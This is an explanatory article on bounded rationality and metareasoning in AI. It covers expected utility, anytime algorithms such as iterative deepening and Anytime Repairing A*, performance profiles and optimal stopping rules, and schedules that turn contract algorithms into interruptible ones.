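# Bounded optimality, anytime algorithms and reasoning about how much to compute

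## Why an agent must decide how long to think

Thinking takes time, and delay usually has drawbacks, so an agent that must choose an action must also decide how much to reason before acting. The study of rational choice by agents with limited time and computing power is called bounded rationality. In artificial intelligence, it took its present form between 1987 and 1991, when researchers worked on algorithms that a user can stop at any moment, ways to estimate whether one more computation is worth the time it takes, and a design standard called bounded optimality, which an agent meets when it runs the best program its hardware can run.

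Tournament chess illustrates the problem. A player whose clock runs out generally loses, however good their position. In principle, a computer can find the best move by minimax search, which follows every line of play to the end of the game, scores the endings, and works backwards on the assumption that each side always picks its best option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon observed that this means evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), estimated that the search would take perhaps 10^50 times too long, so the program would lose on time long before it found the right move.

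Practical chess programs cut the search short, so somebody, either the programmer or the program itself, has to settle where to cut it.

### Expected utility

To say that a decision deserves more thought, one needs some measure of what decisions are worth. The field borrows its measure from decision theory. A utility is a number that stands for how much a decision-maker values an outcome. Where outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility of a choice is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (2001), write it as

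EU(c) = Σ P(o | c) × U(o)

where c is the choice, the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, P(o | c) is the probability of an outcome given the choice, and U(o) is its utility. A rational agent in the classical sense picks the choice with the highest total.

If utility is simply money, a bet with an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20 has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to zero, so the first bet is better. Utility need not be money, and in medicine it might reflect years of life. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, chooses as if maximising expected utility on some scale. That result is a large part of why so many people took maximising expected utility as the definition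 of rational choice.

But the formula has no term for the work of evaluating it. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires people to act on all the logical consequences of what they know, and the digit follows logically from things the bettor already knows. The bettor must therefore compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

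### Object level and metalevel

Most later work separates two kinds of reasoning. Object-level reasoning, such as examining a chess move, is about the task itself. Metalevel reasoning, or metareasoning, is about which object-level computations to perform and when to stop. In Schut and Wooldridge's example, a player reasons at the object level when working out which opening to play, and at the metalevel when wondering whether the opening is worth any thought.

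Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, imagine a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure. A computer assistant must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is put on one unnecessarily, weaning her off may take a long time and expose her to pneumonia, but if she needs one and goes without, she risks cardiac arrest.

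The object-level problem is to compute the probability of respiratory failure and compare it with a threshold. If h is the harm of ventilating a patient who does not need it and b is the benefit of ventilating one who does, the threshold is h / (h + b), the probability at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. If the benefit is four times the harm, for example, treatment is the better choice when the probability of failure exceeds one fifth.

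Calculating that probability from a large network of medical knowledge is slow. Exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard, which in practice means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. During the calculation, a patient who really is in failure gains less and less from treatment. If delay halves the benefit in the example above, the threshold rises from one fifth to one third. The metalevel problem is to judge, using the system's information about its own progress, whether another few seconds of calculation would improve the recommendation enough to outweigh the harm from waiting.

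*Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990) describes a program called Protos that decided how long to compute before giving advice on ventilation. As it computed, it narrowed an upper and a lower bound on the probability of failure. In an urgent case it stopped and recommended an action after 20 seconds, before the bounds had cleared the threshold, so more computing could still have changed its advice. In a less urgent version it continued for 42 seconds, by which time the bounds were tight enough to determine which action was better. The medical evidence was the same in both versions, and only the harm from waiting differed.

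Metareasoning can be simpler than this, and a designer can do it in advance. For example, a rule that limits how many moves ahead a chess program looks is already a metalevel policy. Simple rules have some advantage because metareasoning also takes time, and reasoning about how much metareasoning to do would take more.

### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards that the designer of an agent might aim for. Each involves choosing the best of something, and they differ in what is chosen.

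At every instant, a perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived so far, as though working this out took no time. It need not be omniscient, so it can still be unlucky or lack information. A perfectly rational chess player would maximise its expected points against its actual opponents under the game's time limits. Russell and Subramanian maintain that no program on an ordinary computer can play that way.

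A calculatively rational program eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started deliberating. Exhaustive minimax search does this, but it behaves absurdly in a real game. Even so, a good deal of AI theory aimed at this standard. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, held that researchers should establish what programs could do in principle before worrying about what they could do in practice. Russell and Subramanian think this was probably right in the early days, but they object that people then tried to speed up calculatively rational designs. They doubt that such designs are good starting points, though they admit they have not proved it.

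Under metalevel rationality, an agent makes each decision by carrying out the sequence of computations that gives the best result after accounting for the time and other resources they use. A chess program of this kind would examine the lines of play that lead it to the best move it can find before time runs out. Finding that sequence of computations is often harder than choosing the move. Approximations to metalevel rationality have been useful in practice, but the full version is about as unattainable as perfect rationality.

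A bounded-optimal agent runs a program that performs best, on average, in the environments it will face, out of all the programs its machine can run. Such a program always exists. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess. This argument doesn't identify the program, and Russell and Subramanian remark that they are "not yet ready to announce" which one it is.

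I think the reason for moving from computations to programs is easiest to see in a crude rule of thumb.

Suppose a program always spends three minutes on a move. On any particular move, a different amount of time would probably have worked better, so the rule is hard to justify if each decision is judged separately. Over many games, however, a rule that takes no time to apply may well beat a cleverer one that uses some of the available time to decide how long to think. Judging the program as a whole also makes sense because the program is what designers control.

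### Three kinds of time pressure

How much thought a decision deserves depends on how its value changes with delay. Russell and Subramanian work with three patterns.

In the simplest case, the agent knows the deadline. Acting at any time before it is equally good, and acting after it achieves nothing. The agent may therefore as well keep thinking until the deadline, as long as thinking still helps.

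Often there is no deadline, but each minute of delay loses the agent the same amount, as when a taxi is waiting or a lawyer is charging by the hour. If further thought improves the result less and less, the agent should stop once the next minute's improvement would be worth less than that minute's loss. No real situation is exactly like this, since losses cannot grow forever, but a constant rate is a fair approximation over short periods.

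In the remaining pattern, the deadline falls at random, and the agent knows only how likely it is to come at each moment. Russell and Subramanian's example is a mail-sorting machine that reads the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin, or reject it, before the next one arrives. Letters arrive irregularly, and a late decision causes a jam. In such cases it is better to have a passable answer early and improve it afterwards. It also matters a lot whether the agent gets a warning when the deadline comes. The sorter does, and can act at once on its best answer so far. A researcher deciding whether to publish a paper or polish it further gets no warning, and may find that someone else has published first.

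Horvitz gives a similar list, but with a broader category, "urgency", for any loss that grows with delay. He also adds mixtures, such as a loss that grows until a deadline, after which an answer has no value. More than one category can model the same situation. The patient's declining prospects look like urgency, but one could equally describe her case by the chance of a cardiac arrest at each moment, which is much closer to a random deadline.

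### Origins

Simon started much of this work. In 1955 he proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with a kind of rationality possible for real organisms, which have limited information and computing capacity, and in 1957 he introduced the term "bounded rationality". His best-known suggestion was satisficing, which means considering options until one meets a preset "aspiration level" and then taking it. For example, a driver might decide that any parking space within two streets will do, and take the first one. The driver doesn't have to compare every space in town, but still needs some way to decide how high to set the level. Russell and Subramanian note that one can calculate the best level for certain problems, but that Simon's work produced no general method for designing agents.

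The British mathematician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which is ordinary expected-utility maximisation, from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after taking the costs of deliberation into account. Horvitz and colleagues trace the distinction to a 1952 paper and credit Good's 1968 work on game-playing programs with bringing decision-theoretic metareasoning into machine intelligence. Russell and Subramanian take their definition from a 1971 paper. They read type II rationality as metalevel rationality, because Good seems to have meant the right deliberation for each separate decision, but they allow that other readings are possible. They call Good's fairly simple procedure for controlling search in chess nearly practical but far from optimal.

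Meanwhile, decision analysts were developing ways to value information. In Ronald Howard's 1966 theory, the value of a piece of information is how much better, on average, a person would choose after learning it. A medical test that could not change the treatment therefore has no value for choosing the treatment. In 1968 James Matheson applied similar reasoning to analysis and computation, because a calculation, like a test, uses resources and may or may not change the decision.

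Three lines of work in AI took up these ideas within a few years of one another. At Stanford, Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, used "bounded optimality" to mean choosing the available reasoning strategy with the greatest value after subtracting the loss from delay. The paper compares a sampling method that eventually becomes precise with a simplified model that improves faster at first. In its example, a patient in intensive care is gasping for breath. Delay is harmful from the start, but the sampling method is initially still the better choice. When the patient shows critical signs of poor oxygenation, an answer loses value much faster as time passes, and the simplified model becomes the better choice.

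Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot beside a conveyor belt on which someone places objects at irregular intervals. The robot must classify each object before it reaches the end of the belt, and the longer it studies an image, the more likely it is to be right. When several objects arrive close together, it has little time for each. Dean and Boddy wanted procedures that would have an answer ready whenever time ran out and a better one if they had longer to run. They called these procedures anytime algorithms.

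Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald approached the problem through game-playing search, in work that led to their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. They treated computations as actions with expected utilities. According to Furcy's (1999) summary of the book's opening chapter, they objected that both logicians and decision theorists judged only the product of reasoning, when in practice deliberation and action matter in combination. They also used "bounded optimality" more broadly than Horvitz's 1987 paper had. Horvitz's system chose among strategies it already had, while Russell and Wefald fixed only the machine and left the whole program open to choice.

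## Algorithms that can be stopped at any moment

A conventional algorithm returns its only answer at the end, so stopping it halfway usually leaves nothing to use. It would therefore not suit Dean and Boddy's conveyor-belt robot. Dean and Boddy wanted an anytime algorithm to have an answer ready at any moment, to improve that answer "in some well-behaved manner", and to let a scheduler suspend and resume it with almost no overhead. Many ordinary programs can also be suspended and resumed this way, so the first two properties are mainly what distinguish anytime algorithms. Dean and Boddy accept that a conventional algorithm can do well if the available time hardly varies, because a designer can then tune it to the average case.

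Horvitz developed much the same idea under the name "flexible computation". He complained that algorithms researchers gave full value to a finished solution and none to anything less. He wanted the value of an answer to change continuously with computing time, so that losing a little time would reduce the value only slightly, a property called graceful degradation. With enough time, the answer should converge on the exact one. Because computers work in discrete steps, he also allowed small jumps in value, as long as the designer could limit their size. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, call the two models "essentially identical" and use Dean and Boddy's term, "anytime algorithms", which is now the usual one.

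### Useful properties

In a 1996 survey, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein listed seven properties that an anytime algorithm should have.

One desirable property of an anytime algorithm is measurable quality, meaning that a number can express how good its answer is. Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, describe three kinds of measure. Certainty is the probability that an answer is right, accuracy is how far it can be from the exact answer, and specificity is how much detail it gives. For example, a diagnosis of "penetrating injury" is less specific than one that also identifies the type of instrument. Without such a measure, nobody can judge whether further computing would improve the answer enough to justify the delay.

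Zilberstein also asked for recognisable quality, meaning that the program can quickly work out how good its current answer is while it runs. This is harder to achieve. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A trip of length 250 is excellent if the shortest possible is 245 and terrible if it is 100, but the shortest length is unknown while the program runs. A common solution is to use a lower bound on that length. Removing one leg from a round trip leaves a network that still connects all the cities, so the trip must be at least as long as the shortest such network, which a computer can find quickly. Dividing that network's length by the trip's length gives a cautious estimate of the trip's quality.

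Monotonicity means that the quality of an algorithm's answer never falls as it runs. If the program can recognise how good its answers are, it can easily ensure this by storing the best one it has found so far. Otherwise it may replace a good answer with a worse one, as some language models do when they reason for too long.

Consistency means that similar running times on similar problems give results of similar quality. Without it, past runs are of little use for predicting the current one. Diminishing returns means that the largest improvements come early. An algorithm without this property can still be useful, but the simplest rules for deciding when to stop it may perform very badly.

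The last two properties are interruptibility and preemptibility. An algorithm that is not interruptible may still be a contract algorithm, which can use any amount of time but must be given the amount at the start. Preemptibility is the ability to pause and resume with little overhead. Without it, a machine working on several problems cannot easily switch between them.

### Iterative deepening

A chess program that always searches six moves ahead has no sound basis for choosing a move if time runs out during the search, because it may have examined some of its legal moves thoroughly and others not at all.

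Iterative deepening fixes this by running a series of searches. The program first looks one move ahead and stores the best move it finds. It then starts again and looks two moves ahead, then three, and so on. When time runs out, it abandons the current search and plays the best move from the last search it completed.

Starting again each time wastes little effort. If there are ten legal moves in every position, a search six moves deep reaches a million final positions. The five shallower searches together reach another 111,110, or about 11 per cent more. With 35 legal moves, a typical number in chess, the extra is about 3 per cent. The program can also use the results of the shallower searches to choose which moves to examine first. This helps it skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice, so the whole series can be faster than a single deep search.

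Iterative deepening has only some of Zilberstein's properties. Greenwald and Zilberstein recommend building anytime algorithms out of small steps, since a program that stops during a step has to return the result of the previous one. In iterative deepening, each step is larger than the last. In the example with ten legal moves, if time runs out just before the end of the sixth search, about nine tenths of the program's work goes to waste. A deeper search usually finds a better move, but it can also find a worse one, because the program estimates how good the final positions are and its estimates of the new ones may be wrong. The program also generally can't determine how far its chosen move is from the best.

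### Anytime Repairing A*

Some anytime algorithms, such as Anytime Repairing A*, guarantee the quality of their solutions. Anytime Repairing A* builds on A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path from a start to a goal. For each place s that the search has reached, A* stores g(s), the length of the shortest path found so far from the start to s. It also uses a heuristic h(s), an estimate that never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal. On a map, h(s) could be the straight-line distance to the goal.

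A* keeps a waiting list of places to explore. It repeatedly takes the place with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

and works out the cost of going from there to each neighbour, which is called expanding the place. When no place on the list has a lower f than the goal, the path to the goal is the cheapest possible.

To get an answer sooner, one can multiply the heuristic by an inflation factor ε greater than 1:

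f(s) = g(s) + ε × h(s)

The search now more strongly favours places that seem close to the goal, so it tends to head towards the goal and explore less on the way. The path it finds may no longer be the shortest, but it is at most ε times as long as the shortest one.

To see why, let C be the cost of a cheapest path. Until the search finishes, the waiting list contains a place s on a cheapest path whose g(s) is already correct. Since g(s) + h(s) is at most C, the f of s, which is g(s) + ε × h(s), is at most ε × C. The search ends when the goal's f is no higher than that of any place on the list. Since h is zero at the goal, the goal's f is the cost of the path found, so that cost is at most ε × C.

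This suggests an anytime algorithm that searches with a large ε, then with smaller and smaller values until ε reaches 1 and the path is optimal. But each new search would repeat most of the work of the last one. ARA*, by Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, reuses that work in the following cycle.

1. It searches with the current ε and expands each place at most once. If it finds a cheaper route to a place that it has already expanded, it records the new cost and puts the place on a second list.
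2. It reports the path it has found and the bound on its cost.
3. It lowers ε, moves everything from the second list to the waiting list, sorts the waiting list again, and searches from there, keeping all the values of g.

The second list contains the places whose costs have fallen since the search last updated their neighbours. The earlier results need repair at these places, hence the algorithm's name. Likhachev and colleagues prove that the bound of ε holds even though each search expands a place at most once.

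A small grid example uses inflation factors of 2.5, 1.5 and 1. The first search expands 13 cells, the same number as ordinary A* with the same inflated heuristic. The second expands only one, compared with 15 for a search from scratch, and the third expands nine, compared with 20. The total is 23 expansions, against 48 for three separate searches. A single optimal search would take 20, so in this case getting a usable path early takes only three more expansions.

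The path is often closer to optimal than ε guarantees, and the algorithm can sometimes prove this. The lowest value of g(s) + h(s) among the places on the two lists, with h(s) not multiplied by ε, is a lower limit on the cost of the best path. If the current path has a cost of 24 and this limit is 20, the path's cost is at most 1.2 times that of the best path, even if ε is still 1.5.

Likhachev and colleagues tested Anytime Repairing A* on a simulated robot arm with six joints and more than three billion possible configurations. With ε set to 3, it found a first path in about 0.05 seconds, while a search for the optimal path ran out of memory. They then penalized movements of the joints near the base more heavily, which made the heuristic less informative. Anytime Repairing A* took 11.7 seconds to find a path guaranteed to be within a factor of 4.5 of optimal. Repeated A* searches took 27.4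 minutes to reach the same guarantee, and an earlier anytime version of A* took 8.8 minutes. In a simpler setting, a search for the optimal path finished in 5.3 minutes. Anytime Repairing A* took 5.5 minutes to reach the same result, but it had usable paths long before then.

Anytime Repairing A* is not the best choice for every problem. *Triangle Search*, by Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, describes an algorithm that explores one more option at every depth it has already reached, then goes one level deeper. On sliding-tile puzzles and block-stacking problems, it generally found better solutions sooner than Anytime Repairing A*. But on puzzles about sorting a stack of 50 pancakes, at least one version of Anytime Repairing A* had solved every puzzle before triangle search had solved any. The heuristic there is very accurate and the solutions are long, so exploring widely at every depth mostly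 wastes time.

### Measuring a performance profile

To decide how long to run an algorithm, one needs to know how quickly its answers improve. A performance profile gives the expected quality for each running time. Greenwald and Zilberstein explain how to make one: collect representative problems, run the algorithm on each of them, and record the quality of its answer at short intervals. The expected quality after time t is then

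Q(t) = Σ q × Pr(q | t)

where Pr(q | t) is the proportion of runs that had reached quality q by time t. Hansen and Zilberstein made a profile for the travelling salesman problem by generating and solving a thousand random problems with twelve cities each.

The result can be a table or a formula. A common formula is Q(t) = 1 − exp(−αt), where quality runs from 0 to 1 and a larger α means faster improvement. Formulas are easy to calculate with, but they only approximate the data.

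The full distribution of quality can also matter, because an average leaves out variation. If two route planners produce routes that take the same time on average, but one is much less consistent, a traveller who uses that one may be more likely to miss a train. Quality also depends on the size and type of problem, so designers sometimes measure a separate profile for each class of problem.

### When to stop

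Suppose that each second of delay costs a fixed amount c, in the same units as quality. The net value of stopping at time t is

V(t) = Q(t) − c × t

At the best stopping time, running slightly longer must bring neither a gain nor a loss. The slope of V is therefore zero, which means that

Q′(t) = c

where Q′(t) is the slope of the profile, or the rate at which quality is improving.

For example, let Q(t) = 1 − exp(−0.9t) and let the cost be 0.1 per second. The slope of the profile is 0.9 × exp(−0.9t), so the rule gives

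0.9 × exp(−0.9t) = 0.1

exp(−0.9t) = 1/9

t = ln(9) / 0.9 ≈ 2.44 seconds

At that point, quality is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89, and the net value is about 0.64. Stopping after one second would give a net value of 0.49. Waiting five seconds would raise the quality to 0.99, but the net value would still be only 0.49.

More generally, the best time for a profile of this form is ln(α/c) / α, as long as α is greater than c. Otherwise the algorithm should not run at all, since the cost of running it exceeds the gain from the start. With the cost at 0.1, an algorithm with α = 0.12 should run for only about 1.5 seconds, less than the faster algorithm in the example. An algorithm with α = 0.27 should run for about 3.7 seconds, longer than either algorithm in the example. The best time is short for very slow algorithms because they improve the result too little to justify running longer, and also for very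 fast ones because they soon have little left to improve.

Delay can reduce an answer's value proportionally instead of by a fixed amount per second. In Horvitz's intensive-care example, delay multiplies the value by a factor that shrinks with time. It is then best to stop when the percentage gain in quality per second equals the percentage loss from delay per second. If the answer in the example above loses 10 per cent of its value per second, the best time to stop is about 2.56 seconds.

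The slope rule works because the profile has diminishing returns. But some answers are almost worthless until they reach a certain precision, so their value rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. There can then be two times when the slope equals the rate of loss from delay. At the earlier time the slope is still increasing, so stopping there is worse than stopping a little before or after. The designer has to compare the net value at the later time with the value of not computing at all.

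### Checking progress during the run

The methods described so far set the stopping time before the algorithm starts. Hansen and Zilberstein call this fixed allocation, and it works well if the algorithm improves its solution at a predictable rate. Many algorithms do not, and for those it helps to monitor the progress of the current run.

Suppose that half of a program's problems are easy and half are hard. After one second, the quality is 0.9 on the easy problems and stays there. On the hard ones it is 0.3 and rises by 0.15 per second until it reaches 0.9 at five seconds. The net value is the quality minus 0.1 for each second of running time. The average quality rises by only 0.075 per second after the first second, so the average profile implies that the program should always stop at one second, for an average net value of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A program that checks the quality at one second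 can stop on easy problems, for a net value of 0.8, and run for the full five seconds on hard ones, for a net value of 0.4. Its average net value is 0.6.

To use checks like this, Hansen and Zilberstein replace the ordinary profile with a dynamic performance profile, written Pr(q′ | q, Δt). This is the probability of reaching quality q′ after running for another Δt, given that the current quality is q. Under this model, two runs with equally good current answers have the same prospects, regardless of how they got there.

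The simplest way to use a dynamic profile is to look one step ahead. If U(q, t) is the net value of having an answer of quality q at time t, the program continues as long as

Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) × U(q′, t + Δt) − U(q, t) > 0

where the sum runs over all possible values of q′. This is the slope rule again, except that the program applies it to the answer it actually has. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the rule is optimal if evaluating it takes negligible time and if, once another step stops being worthwhile, no later step can become worthwhile. Shrinking improvements and a cost of delay that never slows down are enough to guarantee the latter.

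The rule can fail when progress pauses. Suppose an algorithm's answer will not improve in the next second but will improve by 0.6 in the second after. If each second of delay subtracts 0.1, running for one more second loses 0.1 overall, while running for two gains 0.4. A program that evaluates only the next second therefore stops too early. Horvitz and his colleague John Breese ran into this problem with an algorithm for calculating probabilities in medical networks.

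Hansen and Zilberstein's solution is to plan all the decisions together. Let V(q, t) be the value of having an answer of quality q at time t if the program makes the best decisions from then on. It is the larger of two numbers:

V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) × V(q′, t + Δt) }

The first is the value of stopping now and the second is the value of continuing. At the last permitted moment the program has to stop, so V equals U for every level of quality. From there one can calculate V backward, one moment at a time, to the start. This method, called dynamic programming, produces a table that shows whether to stop or continue for each combination of quality and time. The designer can prepare the table in advance, so at run time the program only has to look up an entry.

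### The price of checking

Checking quality may itself take time, in which case the program should check less often than after every step, or possibly not at all. Hansen and Zilberstein extend their method to this case by subtracting a fixed amount of utility, C, for each check. The program chooses how much longer to run, Δt, and whether to check quality at the end of that period or stop without checking. If it stops without checking, the expected value is Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) × U(q′, t + Δt). If it checks, the expected value is Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) × V(q′, t + Δt) − C. Dynamic programming again finds the best choice for each level of quality at each time.

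Greenwald and Zilberstein show a policy of this kind for a travelling salesman program with quality levels from 0 to 5 and a limit of 11 time steps. The program runs for five steps before its first check. If quality has reached level 5, it stops. At level 3 or 4, it runs for one more step and checks again, because it may soon be time to stop. At level 2 it runs for three steps before the next check, and at level 1 for four. At level 0 it runs for all six remaining steps without another check. The answer is so poor that the program will almost certainly need the remaining time, so a check is unlikely to change the decision and isn't worth making.

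### Predicting progress without a profile

Hansen and Zilberstein's policies are optimal if the profile is accurate. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein argued in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018) that it often is not. Making a profile can require solving more than a thousand problems to completion, which could take days or weeks, and any change to the algorithm or the computer may require a new one. Even then, the profile describes an average over sample problems that may differ from the ones the program is later given.

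Their method needs no profile. About every tenth of a second, the program records the quality of its current answer. It fits a curve to the results so far and uses it to predict the quality of later answers. The curve rises steeply at first and then levels off, such as a logarithm. In one version, the program stops when the next point on the curve offers no gain in net value, and in the other, it stops when no future point does.

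Svegliato and colleagues compared both versions with Hansen and Zilberstein's corresponding methods, usually on 50 problems of each kind. The table below shows the percentage of achievable net value that each method lost on the travelling salesman problem (lower is better) and its net value on the other tasks (higher is better).

| Task | Full look-ahead, fitted curve | Full look-ahead, prior profile | One step, fitted curve | One step, prior profile |
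|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, 50 cities (loss) | 1.14% | 1.81% | 14.34% | 33.83% |
| Travelling salesman, 90 cities (loss) | 1.39% | 3.65% | 37.43% | 55.58% |
| Job scheduling, 20 jobs (value) | 119.19 | 115.64 | 114.08 | 101.20 |
| Robot path, office (value) | 88.43 | 79.12 | 85.60 | 44.12 |
| Robot path, small mine (value) | 87.90 | 56.02 | 86.72 | 52.91 |

The fitted curve did better in every comparison, but how much better depended on the task. On the travelling salesman problem, looking further ahead mattered much more than fitting a curve. The one-step methods often stopped there during stretches of little improvement. The robot's path planner improves more smoothly, so the one-step method with a fitted curve was nearly as good as the full one. The prior profiles did badly on the robot tasks because performance varied a lot from one problem to another.

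These results don't contradict Hansen and Zilberstein's proof, which assumes an exact profile. The newer method assumes that improvement levels off, since all its curves do. If an algorithm made no progress for a long time and then suddenly improved, the fitted curve would probably not predict the jump, and the program could stop too early. A profile from earlier runs might show that such jumps are common.

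Svegliato and colleagues also tried the full look-ahead version on a real robot that had to cross an office with boxes in the way. Its planner gradually found paths with a lower risk of collision. The robot stopped planning early and took a dangerous route between the boxes when they set a high penalty on time, but planned for longer and went around them when the penalty was low.

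## What it costs not to know the deadline

The distinction between interruptible and contract algorithms comes from a 1991 paper by Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein. Unlike an interruptible algorithm, a contract algorithm must be given its running time at the start, and it may have no useful result until that time is up.

Interruptible algorithms are more convenient, but contract algorithms are often easier to build. As Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues explain in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (2002), a contract algorithm can set its internal parameters to suit the time available, and its data structures are usually simpler. One of their examples is a method for estimating probabilities in large networks. The user limits how many variables the method may consider together, and a higher limit gives a better answer but takes longer. In *Optimal Scheduling of Contract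 Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (2014), López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel mention methods that fill in a large table of partial results. These methods can produce a better approximation when given more time, but may give no answer if they are stopped before the table is full.

Often nobody knows the deadline. A trading program, for example, may have to decide whether to buy or sell the instant a price changes. A general method can turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one, and researchers have worked out exactly how much time the method wastes in the worst case.

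### The doubling schedule

Russell and Zilberstein run the contract algorithm for one unit of time, then restart it for two units, then four, then eight, and so on. When interrupted, the system returns the result of the last run that finished. The method assumes only that a longer run never gives a worse result.

The worst time for an interruption is just before a run finishes, because the system has spent time on that run but has no result from it. The table below shows what the system has just before each run finishes.

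| Length of current run | Starts at | Finishes at | Longest run finished before then | Finishing time divided by that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 15 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

In general, the run of length 2^k finishes at time 1 + 2 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1, which is slightly less than four times the length of the previous run. So if the system is interrupted at any time t after the first unit, it has already finished a run of length at least t/4. Just before time 15, for example, it has spent four units on the run whose answer it returns, three on shorter runs which that one replaced, and almost eight on an unfinished run that it can't use.

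### The acceleration ratio

The acceleration ratio of a schedule is the highest value that T / ℓ(T) can approach, where ℓ(T) is the length of the longest run finished by time T. For the doubling schedule it is 4, so on a machine four times as fast, this schedule would always return an answer at least as good as the original machine could produce with the deadline known in advance.

This holds for every contract algorithm, whatever its performance profile. But the ratio measures lost time, and the loss in quality can be much larger or smaller. With the profile Q(t) = 1 − exp(−0.9t), cutting a run from four seconds to one reduces quality from 0.97 to 0.59. Cutting it from 20 seconds to five reduces quality only from almost 1 to 0.99.

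Doubling is not the only option. Suppose each run is a times as long as the last, with a greater than 1. The run of length a^k finishes at

1 + a + … + a^k = (a^(k+1) − 1) / (a − 1)

and the longest run finished before then has length a^(k−1). Dividing the first by the second gives a number that approaches a² / (a − 1) as k grows, so this is the acceleration ratio. It is lowest when a = 2, because

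a² / (a − 1) − 4 = (a − 2)² / (a − 1)

and the right-hand side is zero at a = 2 and positive everywhere else. If the runs grow more slowly, the system spends too much time on results that it soon replaces. If they grow faster, it stands to lose too much on the unfinished run. Growth factors of 1.5 and 3 both give a ratio of 4.5.

Iterative deepening in chess is a schedule of this kind, in which each deeper search is a new contract. If every position has ten legal moves, each search takes about ten times as long as the last, so the ratio is about 11. The designer can't choose to double the time instead, because a search can't go a fraction of a move deeper. This calculation ignores the time a chess program saves by reusing earlier results.

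### Why no schedule does better

Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no schedule on a single processor has a ratio below 4. A later proof by Bernstein and colleagues covers any number of processors and reduces to a short argument when there is only one.

It is enough to consider schedules in which each run is longer than the last. Let S(k) be the time when run k finishes. The length of run k is then S(k) − S(k−1). Just before run k+1 finishes, run k is the longest finished run, so a schedule with ratio r must satisfy

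S(k+1) ≤ r × (S(k) − S(k−1))

Now let g(k) = S(k+1) / S(k), the factor by which the total time grows from one finish to the next. Dividing both sides by S(k) gives

g(k) ≤ r × (1 − 1 / g(k−1))

If r is less than 4, g² − rg + r is positive for every g, so the right-hand side is always smaller than g(k−1) and the growth factor must shrink with every run. It can't level off, because at the limit it would have to satisfy g ≤ r × (1 − 1/g), which is impossible for the same reason. It would therefore eventually fall below 1, which can't happen because a run would then finish before the one preceding it.

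Suppose, for example, that the ratio is 3.9 and the total time triples from one finish to the next. It can then grow by a factor of at most 2.6 by the following finish, then 2.4, then 2.275. The sixteenth of these limits is about 0.98, which would require the total time to shrink, so the schedule has broken down by then.

The factor of 4 assumes that the interruption comes at the worst time. Under the doubling schedule, T / ℓ(T) is about 2 just after a run finishes and rises steadily to about 4 just before the next one finishes. If the interruption is equally likely to come at any moment up to some distant limit, the average is about 3. López-Ortiz and colleagues prove that the best schedule for the worst case is not the best on average. By their formula, a growth factor of about 2.41 reduces the average to 2.91 and raises the worst case only to 4.12.

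### Predicting the interruption

Sometimes a designer can predict fairly well when the interruption will come. A hospital's diagnostic system, for instance, will probably have to answer shortly before a scheduled operation. The simplest approach would be a single run that ends at the predicted time. This wastes no computing time if the prediction is right, but if the surgeon asks early, there may be no answer.

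Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, look for schedules that benefit from a good prediction and still limit the damage from a bad one. The designer first chooses r, the worst ratio they will accept however wrong the prediction is. Runs that grow by a factor a meet this limit if a² / (a − 1) ≤ r, which means that a must lie between

(r − √(r² − 4r)) / 2 and (r + √(r² − 4r)) / 2

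The designer picks the largest permitted factor and then lengthens or shortens all the runs in proportion, so that one of them finishes exactly at the predicted time. When that run finishes, the total time is 1 + 1/a + 1/a² + … times its length, or about a / (a − 1) times. For the largest permitted a, this equals the smaller of the two numbers above. The ratio for an exact prediction is therefore

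(r − √(r² − 4r)) / 2

and Angelopoulos and Kamali prove that no schedule with the same worst-case limit can do better.

| Worst ratio accepted | Growth factor | Ratio if the prediction is exact | Share of time spent on the returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 3.62 | 1.38 | 72% |
| 6 | 4.73 | 1.27 | 79% |
| 10 | 8.87 | 1.13 | 89% |

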